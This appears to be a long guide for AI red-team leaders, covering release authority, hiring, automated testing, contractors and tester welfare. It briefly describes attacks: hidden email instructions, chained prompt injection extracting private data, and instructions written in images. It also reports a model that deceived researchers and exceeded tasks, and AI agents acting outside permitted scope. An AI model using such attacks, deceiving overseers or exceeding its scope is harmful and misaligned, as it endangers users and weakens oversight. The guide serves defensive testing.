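Other OpenAI staff took wider concerns about the company's security to its leaders and board, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". In August, according to one of the sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security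 work. These complaints were about protecting OpenAI's secrets rather than testing its models. But they suggest that access to the board, though valuable to a red team's leader, does not guarantee an answer that staff find convincing.

### Advice, a required answer or a veto

A red team can have three degrees of power over a release. It can advise, require an executive to answer its findings before the product ships, or block the release.

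If testers only advise on release, the decision stays with people who can see the drawbacks of delay as well as the dangers of release, and who will have to answer for both. When a "serious" rating can't stop a launch by itself, engineers also have less reason to fight over it, and testers have less reason to hesitate before giving it. Sometimes advice is enough. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found that it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

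That case is encouraging, but it came at an unusual time. Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and that same month it disclosed that its models had got into government websites. Executives had strong reason to listen to bad news. They can more easily ignore advice in an ordinary month, when doing so has no consequences and leaves no record.

A company can make its red team harder to ignore by requiring a named executive to answer each serious finding in writing. The executive must state whether the company will repair the flaw, restrict the product or accept the risk, and the product can't ship until they do. The executive still makes the decision but can't accept a risk by ignoring the finding, and anyone who reads the file a year later can see who decided what.

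Yet the two OpenAI employees did get an answer, which was about the schedule. An executive who has to answer twenty findings before Friday may write "risk accepted, business need" for all of them. The mandate can make this harder by requiring each answer to describe the harm the executive expects and what the company will do if it happens, and by requiring that copies go to the board's risk committee. Limiting the duty to answer to serious and critical findings also helps, because people read short files more carefully.

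A veto is the only power that can stop a release after an executive has read and understood the red team's findings and decided to go ahead. In 2003, the board investigating the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with the sole power to waive technical requirements and no responsibility for schedules or costs. The board's reasoning applies quite well to AI, since someone responsible for a launch date is badly placed to decide which safety rules can be relaxed. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because NASA had detailed technical requirements to waive, while an AI red team often has to argue about whether an answer is harmful at all.

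There are good reasons not to give a red team a veto. Its members mostly see a product's failures and little of what it does for people, so they would probably block some releases that were worth the risk. Those mistakes would be hard to discover, because nobody sees how a blocked product would have done. A veto also turns every argument about a severity rating into an argument about the launch, which increases the pressure to lower the rating. A leader who has used it once, at the cost of a quarter's revenue, may not dare to use it again. Executives who resent the veto can get around it by narrowing the team's scope.

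Most companies could reasonably require an answer to every serious finding and allow a temporary hold for critical ones. The red team's leader could stop a release for up to five working days, and only the board's risk committee or an executive outside the product side could lift the hold sooner. Someone else would still make the release decision, but the hold would give them time to make it. Nobody has compared these arrangements experimentally, so the case for a hold rests on judgement. A company whose products could help someone build a weapon might well want to give the leader a full veto for that one kind of test.

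Under the large developers' published frameworks, internal safety reviewers have a role closer to advising than deciding. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group and the board's Safety and Security Committee still existed in October 2026, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, addressed an open letter to both. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also names a Mission Advisory Council among the bodies responsible for overseeing safety.

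In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the deployment decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision, the supporting report and any feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* had a corporate governance body judge whether the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities was adequate. None of these documents gave the testers a veto. Companies revise them often, so a leader negotiating a mandate should work from the current text.

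Outside rules don't add a veto either. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice may go ahead with a model only if its gravest risks are acceptable, but they decide that themselves. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues list its commitments as internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Reviewing findings doesn't necessarily give the committee the power to stop a release.

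### Signs that nobody is listening

A company may quietly ignore a red team's mandate, even a good one. The team's leader can usually detect this by tracking a few counts over several launches.

Late builds are the easiest to record. The leader notes when each build was due, when it arrived and whether the release date moved with it. Software is often late for innocent reasons, and if a build arrives a week late but the launch also slips a week, the testers still have the time they were promised. If builds arrive late and launch dates stay the same, the company is making up for its delays by cutting testing time.

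Severity ratings need more care because some of them should change. If an engineer shows that an attacker could never reach a flaw, for example, the testers should lower its rating. The leader should compare each finding's first and last ratings and check who asked for any change and when. If eighteen of the year's twenty changes lowered the rating, and most of those came in the final week before a launch, evidence about the flaws probably wasn't the only reason.

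Repeat findings are flaws that the team reported in one product and then found again in the next. They may mean that engineers blocked the testers' exact wording without fixing the cause. Prompt injection will keep recurring regardless, because no known defence removes it, so a count of repeat findings should include only flaws that had a proper fix available.

The leader also counts unsigned risks, which are serious findings still open on launch day that nobody has formally accepted. The count should be zero. The leader should take even one to the risk committee at its next meeting, because it means the company shipped a known danger without anyone deciding to. For the other three counts, the leader should wait for a pattern, since a single bad launch proves little.

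### Fifteen days on paper

Larch, an invented company, is preparing to launch an assistant that reads customers' email and pays their bills. Its red team has three testers and 15 working days, or 45 tester-days. The leader sets aside 36 for testing, six for retesting fixes and three for the report.

The build arrives four days late but the launch date doesn't change, so the team loses 12 tester-days and has 33 left. The testers then find six serious flaws. In the worst one, a hidden instruction makes the assistant forward private mail to a stranger. Retesting the first repair takes three tester-days and shows that a reworded attack still succeeds, and retesting the second repair takes two more. Retesting the other five flaws takes two tester-days for an attachment that carries a similar instruction, three for a doctored invoice, one for a bill that the assistant pays twice, and two each for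 a leak of another customer's address and a dangerous summary of a pharmacy's dosage advice. In total, the retests take 15 tester-days instead of six.

After the report, 15 tester-days remain for looking for new flaws:

| Area | Planned | Done | Untested | Serious findings | Retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in email | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Payments | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Other customers' data | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
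| Advice on health and money | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Languages other than English | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total tester-days (findings: number) | 36 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 15 |

The product unit can now truthfully report that it has closed all six serious findings, but the team has done just 42% of its planned testing and none in other languages. An executive who reads only the unit's report will probably think the product is in good shape. The team lost 21 tester-days, 12 to the late build and nine to the extra retests.

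The remaining tests in the plan would take three testers seven working days, but the work will probably take longer because the testers will find more flaws, which will need retesting. The team found six serious flaws in 15 tester-days, and at the same rate it would find about eight more in the remaining 21. Each flaw has needed an average of two and a half tester-days of retesting, so eight would add nearly seven working days. The rate may be lower if the testers began with the attacks most likely to work, or higher in languages that nobody has tried. The leader should ask for nearly three weeks and explain that the half set aside for retesting is a guess.

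Larch could launch in English only, which would cut the untested work from 21 tester-days to 13. That work would take a little over four working days before any retests. It could also launch on the original date. If the red team can only advise, its leader sends the table to the head of the product unit with no assurance that anyone will read the fourth column. If the mandate requires an answer, an executive outside the unit has to sign to accept the 21 tester-days of untested work before the assistant starts paying bills.

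## Hiring: numbers, skills, contractors and automated testing

Larch's red team ran out of time before it tested any language other than English. An extra tester would have helped only if they could judge answers in one of the untested languages. A leader who asks for more staff therefore needs to know which skills the team lacks as well as how many weeks of work it has.

### Skills to employ, borrow or buy

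A red team leader can employ people with a skill, borrow them from another department for a few days, or hire contractors. Employing people makes most sense for skills that nearly every test requires, usually security, machine learning and writing.

Good security testers can turn several small weaknesses into a serious attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which testers wrote all the prompts by hand. They began with prompts in a language for which the model had little training data, which revealed an application's internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the application write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data.

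Machine-learning knowledge helps testers avoid pointless attacks, such as sending instructions in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, to a small model that may be unable to follow them. But most attacks don't need advanced mathematics. The Microsoft team found that simple tricks often worked as well as methods that calculate the best wording from a model's internals. One vision model usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when testers wrote the instructions across an image. A team can probably manage with one or two machine-learning specialists and hire the others for their inventiveness.

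Interviewers can easily undervalue writing skill. An engineer has to reproduce a failure from the tester's report, and an executive may accept or refuse the risk after reading one page of it. Asking candidates to write up one flaw for both an engineer and an executive takes an hour and would probably reveal more than another technical puzzle.

Deciding whether to employ subject experts is harder. Microsoft's testers used language models to judge whether an answer contained hate speech or explicit sexual content. They found this less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they turned to specialists. A developer of the most capable models may have enough work to employ a biologist, while most other companies need one for a few days a year. The red team may be able to borrow child-safety specialists from the department that handles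 abuse on the company's services.

With written guidelines, a team can keep using an expert's advice after the expert leaves. Microsoft's team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines cover scenarios to try, examples of acceptable and risky answers, and the severity of possible harm to the user. Testers without clinical training can use them, although a clinician should still review doubtful cases.

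A red team that tests in several languages needs people who know the cultures as well as the vocabulary. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safety training was only in English, but refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. That is reassuring for three widely spoken languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues want more research on languages with less training text and on places where people have different ideas of what is harmful.

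Some testers know a harm because they have experienced it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recommends treating people targeted by stereotypes as experts by experience, not as crowd workers recruited to enlarge a sample. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, warn that inviting people to do this work can become exploitative, and that companies may rely unfairly on their own minority employees. A leader should pay these testers an expert's rate and shouldn't assume, without asking, that the team's only Muslim or gay member will do the work.

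### Three documented teams

Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or a little more than 20 operations a year. It concentrated on application security in 2021 and increasingly tested for harmful content afterwards. Even if the team now works several times faster, it can't examine most of the products and features that Microsoft reviews before release each year. A central team like this needs generalists and someone who is good at deciding what not to test.

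According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI recruited a different group of outside testers for each model. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misinformation and bias. Employees usually set the first priorities, because they know the model and have seen early results, and the outsiders then add risks that the employees missed. More than 50 experts helped test GPT-4, but Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online services. Ahmad and colleagues concede that such testing takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may not manage it on a large scale.

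Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is more specialised. In December 2024, Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal that it had grown to 11 people under Logan Graham and assessed catastrophic risks. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) credits it with improving the company's reputation for safety. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with two research groups, one studying AI's effects on society and the other its effects on the economy, to form the Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic says the institute is staffed by machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists and aims to tell the world what the company is learning, so candidates for such a team should probably be able to write for the public. The red team still does technical work, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*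 (2026) mentions a project in which the team used Anthropic's model Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities.

Team size alone is a poor guide to how much testing a company does. Ren and colleagues interviewed people at technology companies whose red teams ranged from six people to fifty. One person on the team of fifty worked in a group of four that monitored lists of keywords. A company that buys most of its testing may employ very few testers and still test more than a company with a large team.

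### What automated testing has changed

An automated attack tool sends a system many prompts, varies their wording and often uses another language model to score the answers. An AI agent can also choose its next step based on what it has just learned. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, selects and runs the attacks, scores the results and prepares a report. They say it reduces weeks of work to hours, but they work for Dreadnode, the company that built it. Microsoft has built a set of agents that find vulnerabilities, assess the risk and also repair the defences, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft built an agentic security system* (2026).

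An earlier Dreadnode study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), compared automated and manual attacks on language models, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 online challenges. People who used automation at some point solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attackers were about five times faster.

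The gap probably exaggerates what automation adds. Participants chose their own methods, and someone who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more persistent to begin with. The challenges also had definite solutions that a computer could check, but testers have no such check for whether a chatbot's advice would harm a depressed teenager.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 40 security testers in pairs, mainly by experience, and avoided self-selection by randomly choosing one of each pair to work with an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

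| | With AI | Without AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The agent alone found plenty in the outer part of the network but never got inside. Human testers without AI made 16 distinct findings that nobody in the AI group made, 11 of them of high or critical severity, and one of these testers had the highest score in the study. Four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's out-of-scope actions, but many of the others also went out of scope.

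This test covered an ordinary computer network, so it is better evidence about security testing than about harmful answers. The agent's column also comes from a single run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found, over 400 runs, that even the most reliable model fully succeeded in only 85% of attempts. The runs took minutes, so a leader who relies on an agent can easily repeat them.

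Agents are improving quickly. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude lagged behind the best human teams on the toughest security challenges. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the strongest agent scored well enough to place second among the top ten human teams, at a cost of about $96. Advanced agents beat most human teams in roughly a fifth of the time. People and agents also struggled with different tasks, which is a good reason to use both.

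Automated attackers can become repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained an automated attacker three times. Each time, its success rate rose, but the variety of its attacks on a given behaviour fell by 37% to 39%, and it relied more on hypothetical scenarios. The loss of variety was smaller when the researchers compared prompts of similar length. A team that tracks only the success rate could miss this loss.

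People also still write the tools' instructions, and the wording affects how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and method the same and changed only the instructions, over 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Other features of the instructions may explain part of these differences. The harm named in the instructions affected the results nearly as much as the choice of model to attack.

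A leader should therefore hire fewer people to type a hundred variations of a prompt, and more who can choose which harm to test for, instruct an agent, check its evidence and stop it in time. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of security testing, and 85% said they would keep people involved even if AI could do all the technical work, most often to control risks and boundaries. An interviewer could give each candidate an agent and a small test network with one forbidden machine, then see whether the candidate notices when the agent goes near it.

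Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more specialised knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. That favours hiring experienced specialists over juniors, but a team that hires no juniors will eventually run short of experienced testers. Regular sessions without AI would give newcomers practice and might catch flaws that agents miss. Some testers may already be willing to work this way. Eleven of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but avoided relying on those available, which they thought didn't suit their work. The tools have improved since those interviews.

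### A headcount calculation

Rowan, an invented company, plans four major launches and eight minor ones next year. Its red team's leader estimates the work as follows:

| Work | Person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Major launches: 4, at 12 weeks each | 48 |
| Minor launches: 8, at 4 weeks each | 32 |
| Retesting: half the time above | 40 |
| Reports: 1 week per launch | 12 |
| Incidents and newly published attacks | 20 |
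| Upkeep of automated tools | 24 |
| Total | 176 |

Each tester at Rowan can test for 34 weeks a year. The other 18 weeks go to leave (five), public holidays (two), sickness (one), training (three), meetings and interviews (three), and recovery after work with disturbing material (four). The year's work takes 176 person-weeks, so Rowan needs about 5.2 testers, and the leader should ask for six, plus the leader's own post. Four testers would supply only 136 person-weeks. The shortfall of 40 equals the whole allowance for retesting, which a hurried team would probably drop.

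Six testers are enough for the year but perhaps not for every month. Two major launches in the same four weeks would need 38 person-weeks of testing, retesting and reports, and six testers can supply at most 24. The leader can either ask the company to move a launch or bring in contractors for the other 14 person-weeks.

Executives may ask why automation doesn't shrink the team. Suppose new tools halve the 80 person-weeks of launch testing, but checking their results takes 15 person-weeks and the extra flaws they find raise retesting from 40 to 60. The total workload falls only from 176 to 171. The retesting estimate is cautious, since testers with AI in the study by Yu and colleagues made almost three times as many findings as those without. The saving is larger if the tools can also repeat old attacks after each repair. If that cuts retesting to 30 person-weeks, the total falls to 141,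 and Rowan can manage with five testers.

The 12 person-weeks for a major launch is the least certain figure. A new leader can only guess it, so the team should record its actual hours from the first launch onward and redo the calculation after the third.

### Contractors and crowd workers

Contractors can cover a busy month or supply a rare language, but they often bear risks that the company would otherwise carry. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research see growing efforts to shift red teaming from employees to data-work suppliers, often overseas. They compare this to social media companies outsourcing content moderation, the removal of harmful posts, to people with few protections. Their essay draws on their earlier research rather than a new study of red teams, and they stress how little the public knows about who does this work.

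Early in the development of its models, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowd workers, who take short tasks through an online platform, to attack a chatbot and judge its answers. Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed worked for outsourcing firms. One was the tester who attacked the weather-forecasting system, and the other described how his firm trained unusually aggressive customers to join the professional testers.

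Consent is hard to ensure for both employees and crowd workers. Employees have more job security, but Gillespie and colleagues doubt that employees can always refuse a request. Crowd workers can close the browser at any time but may lose all pay for the task. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of crowd work with harmful content, found that workers wanted to skip or leave such tasks without penalty, while task designers wanted complete results. It suggests that platforms pay workers for the part they have finished.

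Several workers in the study asked for higher pay, but the task designers worried that it would draw people into work they would otherwise avoid. Both have a point, since a bonus for reading violent material compensates for a real burden but is hardest to refuse for the people who most need the money. One way around this is to offer a milder task at the same hourly rate, and to give those who choose the disturbing one paid time off afterwards.

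Short contracts and secrecy make the other problems worse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) identifies insecure contract work, limited healthcare and a lack of open discussion, possibly because of confidentiality agreements, as obstacles to safe working conditions in comparable jobs. A contractor who hopes for a renewal also has an obvious reason to keep a severe finding mild. A fair contract would include at least these terms:

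- The company describes the kind of material before the tester accepts, and asks again if it changes.
- The tester earns an hourly or daily rate that doesn't depend on the number of findings.
- The tester can refuse or stop a task, keeps the pay for time already worked, and stays eligible for other work.
- The confidentiality clause permits conversations with a doctor or therapist and doesn't restrict reports that the law protects.
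- The red team's leader, not the product unit, decides on renewal.

These terms need to bind the supplier as well, because generous terms from the client won't help much if the supplier can still dock the worker's pay. Contractors' legal protection varies and is often weaker than employees', so the leader shouldn't assume that the law will cover what the contract leaves out.

### Outside experts and university labs

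Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. Through it, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests directly. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft sets no deliverables and doesn't tie the research to its products. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, gives the same figure for a lab at the University of Washington. If the other 16 labs each received the same amount, the gifts total $450,000.

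A lab that receives such a gift may produce a method that every red team can use, or nothing that helps Microsoft this year, so a leader shouldn't count the lab as part of the workforce. For a test with a deadline, the leader needs either people from the specialist network or a contract.

Whether payment by the tested company biases the results depends largely on what the expert could lose. The experiment with auditors in Gujarat gives reason to expect bias when a company chooses and pays its own examiner. An unrestricted gift creates less pressure because the recipient doesn't owe the company a particular result. But Microsoft selected the labs, and a researcher who hopes for another gift may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

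Experts can become dependent on a developer even if it doesn't pay them in cash. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies often compensate experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can give outside testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Such access may make an expert more dependent than money does, because the expert can earn a fee elsewhere but can get an early look at a developer's next model only from that developer.

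Outsiders sometimes contradict the company they examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic cited as evidence. One public disagreement doesn't show how many other reviewers softened their views.

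A company can reduce the pressure on a paid expert by agreeing a flat fee in advance, whatever the findings, and by hiring the expert for several tests, so that one harsh report doesn't end the work. Someone outside the product unit should choose the expert, and the published report should disclose the payment. Government institutes avoid the problem of fees. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes an agreement with the American centre to develop adversarial tests, including shared datasets and procedures.

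### Grading and promotion

Testers will soon learn to file trivial findings if their promotion depends on the number they file, and to find little if the company rewards them for causing no trouble. Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a hunt for as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible.

The scoring method of Yu and colleagues removes some of the padding. They merged repeated claims, checked each finding against evidence of the attack, and accepted only results that mattered on their own. For example, copying more data from a database the tester had already accessed didn't count again. Two experts then rated severity independently and agreed on 115 of 128 findings, and a third helped settle the rest. Critical findings scored eight points, high five, medium three, low two and informational one.

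That scale was sensible for comparing groups in an experiment, but it would be a bad way to choose whom to promote. For example, one tester, Ruth, files 20 informational findings and four low ones, which earn 28 points. Over the same months, Karim files two critical findings and one high one, which earn 21. Tom tests a well-built payment system, finds nothing and earns zero. Karim has clearly contributed more than Ruth, and Tom would have earned zero whether he was careful or lazy.

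To judge Tom, the leader has to examine the testing itself. A good record lists what he tried, why, how often and what he left out, in enough detail for a colleague to repeat a random sample of the tests. The leader can also have an engineer plant a known flaw in some test builds. If Tom usually finds the planted flaws, he is more believable when he reports finding no real ones. Testers should know in advance that some builds will contain planted flaws, and the engineer must remove every one before release.

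A promotion panel can avoid rewarding volume by reading the same number of reports from each tester, for example three that the tester chooses and two at random. It should consider how serious the harm was, how sound the evidence was and whether an engineer could act on the report. If a tester promptly withdraws a mistaken finding, the panel should count that as good judgement. It should also check whether the tester stayed within the permitted scope, since an agent can increase both findings and violations.

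Some valuable work produces no findings in the tester's own name. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned prompts from human testers into automated checks that it could rerun on later models. A panel should credit whoever builds such a check, trains a colleague or explains why a phrase is offensive in Tamil, so that these jobs do not become favours. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies treated work on AI ethics as a low-status "chore" and often gave it to women or members of other underrepresented groups.

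Paying for each flaw found is safer with outsiders than with employees, because outsiders don't depend on the company for a career and the company can reject worthless reports. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* describes a contest with a 50% bonus for high-severity flaws, which gives researchers a reason to look for serious ones. Employees need steadier terms and a senior technical grade with a manager's pay, or the best testers will have to stop testing to get a raise.

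## Protecting testers' mental health and morale

Even testers with fair pay and good prospects may sleep badly because of the job. Some are distressed by the material they handle, and others suspect that nobody acts on what they find. Counselling can help with the first problem, but the second requires product managers to act on the flaws testers report.

### Asking for the harm

Red-team testers have to imagine a harm, ask the system for it, and find a better way to ask when it refuses, whereas content moderators review what other people have made. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who take on the persona of a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan such a person might follow, and judge the system's answer. Testers also play people at risk, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice.

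Playing an offender convincingly takes research. For *AURA*, a study of people who work with harmful content, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed one tester who read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language. The study also found that the better people were at getting a model to produce something harmful, the worse they could feel about themselves. Moderators can think of the cruel pictures they remove as somebody else's, but that is harder for testers, who prompted the model to produce the harmful content.

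*When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor" and argues that employers should treat its effects as a workplace hazard. It divides the job into four tasks and matches each with an older profession:

| Profession | Task it shares with red teaming | Known strain | Measure to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a malicious or suffering person | Taking on a character's thoughts or symptoms | A routine for leaving the role |
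| Therapists | Thinking constantly about harm | Compassion fatigue, a dulling of sympathy | A varied caseload |
| Conflict photographers | Recording harm | Trauma from images | Watching for one's own warning signs |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harm repeatedly | Insomnia, intrusive thoughts | Support from colleagues; smaller, silent images |

The argument depends on whether acting out harm hurts the person doing it when there is no victim. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, so testing a chatbot is probably less stressful than testing a system that speaks or makes video. The paper also mentions trauma symptoms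 among slaughterhouse workers and veterans who had killed, but they harmed living beings, so the comparison is much weaker.

### What researchers have measured

That paper argues from research on other jobs, a newspaper essay by two people who had tested AI systems, and data that Zhang and colleagues collected. It has no participants of its own, so citing it as a measurement of harm to red teamers misreads it. Its recommendations are proposals, and it calls for research to test them.

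In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, interviewed 22, and discussed their recommendations with 14 in workshops. Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming. Four of those nine and one of those seven did only red teaming.

On average, survey respondents rated their sleep quality between fair and good (3.46 out of 5) and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts (2.56 on a seven-point scale), though one described the job as "scarring" their brain for money. People who spent more hours a week with such content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link was somewhat stronger for hours worked without a break (0.43). These correlations suggest that weekly hours account statistically for about 13% of the variation in sleep, and hours without a break for about 18%.

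That is enough to justify a limit on long sessions. But the survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show that exposure caused the bad sleep. Most respondents were also moderators, and 61% of the whole group spent 30 to 40 hours a week with the content, while red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week, an hour and a half at a stretch. The survey didn't diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *When Testing AI Tests Us* lists symptoms of PTSD among the things red teamers report, but the answers of the nine red teamers in this survey can't support that claim.

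When workshop participants voted on the problems the researchers had identified, moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values, was among the three they found least accurate. But only one of the 14 participants described their role as testing AI.

In newer interviews that Ren and colleagues conducted in China, testers who label violent or pornographic images and video seemed to suffer most. One woman at an e-commerce company said that testing for AI-generated pornography there had passed from men to women. Some men complained that it affected their private lives, and they moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more "stable", and eventually women did all of it. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and this account comes largely from one of them, but a leader can check for the same pattern by looking at who is assigned which work.

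The literature is also less varied than it looks. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the Zhang study, *When Testing AI Tests Us* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, and the two later papers both rely on the Zhang survey. Crowd workers in Anthropic's early red teaming felt positive about their tasks, which is some evidence against harm, but the people hurt most may have left before any researcher could ask them. No large survey of red teamers appears to exist.

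Moderators are easier to study because there are so many of them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* summarises a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and colleagues, in which those who saw distressing content more often were also more distressed. According to the summary, "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe lasting distress. The word "only" doesn't fit such a high figure, so a leader should check the original survey before quoting it.

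Spence and colleagues also found that moderators who talked to coworkers were less distressed, as were those who had access to mental health services. Those who used the services were not significantly better off, but counselling may still help. People in the worst state are the most likely to seek it, which could hide a benefit.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, more than 11,000 of whom could claim at least $1,000 each. It also promised regular sessions with licensed counsellors, and tools that mute the sound and show video in black and white. YouTube settled a similar case for about $4.3 million two years later. No court decided whether the work caused the injuries, so the settlements don't prove that it did. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis includes repeated exposure to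 traumatic material at work among its criteria for PTSD, and that moderators have used this to support their claims.

A red team's leader can reasonably follow content moderation in limiting long exposure and giving people time to talk to colleagues. Moderators' rates of distress don't apply to red teamers, because red teamers usually see less harmful material but take a more active part in producing it. Automation may narrow this difference. If agents write the prompts and people judge only the doubtful answers, testers will produce less of this material themselves but may see more of it per hour. *When Testing AI Tests Us* warns that the material left for people could be the most disturbing.

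### From the job advert to the last day

Nobody appears to have tested any protective measure on red teamers against a comparison group. The evidence comes from other professions or from people's own ratings, but many of the measures are cheap enough to try anyway.

Informed consent begins with the job advert. Several people in the Zhang study had misjudged the work before they started, and one called their own team's current advert "absurdly vague". An advert should name the kinds of material and say that the work involves role-play. Candidates can then see a few mild examples and withdraw without giving a reason. The leader should ask for consent again whenever the work changes, because someone who agreed to read violent text hasn't agreed to watch violent video. A warning lets people decide for themselves, though there is no evidence yet on whether it helps them cope better.

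A right to refuse topics does little to protect testers if using it hurts their chances of promotion, so the leader should keep the list of refusals private and never ask for reasons. Someone else then has to do the refused work, and it can all end up with one group, as the case of the Chinese e-commerce company shows. Counting the hours each person spends on severe material every quarter would reveal this. Separately from the law on abuse imagery, the leader should also ask whether a topic needs to be tested in that form at all.

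Limits on exposure have the most research behind them, though that research comes from content moderation. Earlier studies tried greyscale, blurring, hidden faces and muted sound. Respondents in the Zhang study rated speed controls for video and audio most useful, at 4.1 out of 5. Testers should be able to switch filters off, since one moderator needed black and white but another had to see the whole picture to understand its context. Conflict journalists compare traumatic images to radiation, whose harm depends on the dose, but nobody has established a safe level of exposure for testers.

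Red teams can also reduce the burden of inventing harmful prompts. One tester liked sending prompts from an existing set because the tester could think, "I didn't come up with this." An automated agent that writes the prompts might give the same relief.

The argument for rotating testers between topics comes from social work, where researchers recommend giving each person a variety of cases so that they can use all their skills. A tester might spend one week on extremist role-play and the next on prompt injection. However, a tester who frequently changes topics has less time to become good at any of them. The effect of rotation on red teamers' health is unknown.

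After a session playing a persona, testers need a way to leave the role. Actors "de-role" by reminding themselves who they are apart from the character, and "debrief" by discussing with others how the part felt. A tester can keep a separate computer profile for offender personas, close it at the end, and go for a walk with a colleague. Some journalists take a minute to imagine putting on a raincoat before they look at traumatic images. These routines come from theatre and journalism, and it is a guess that they would help testers.

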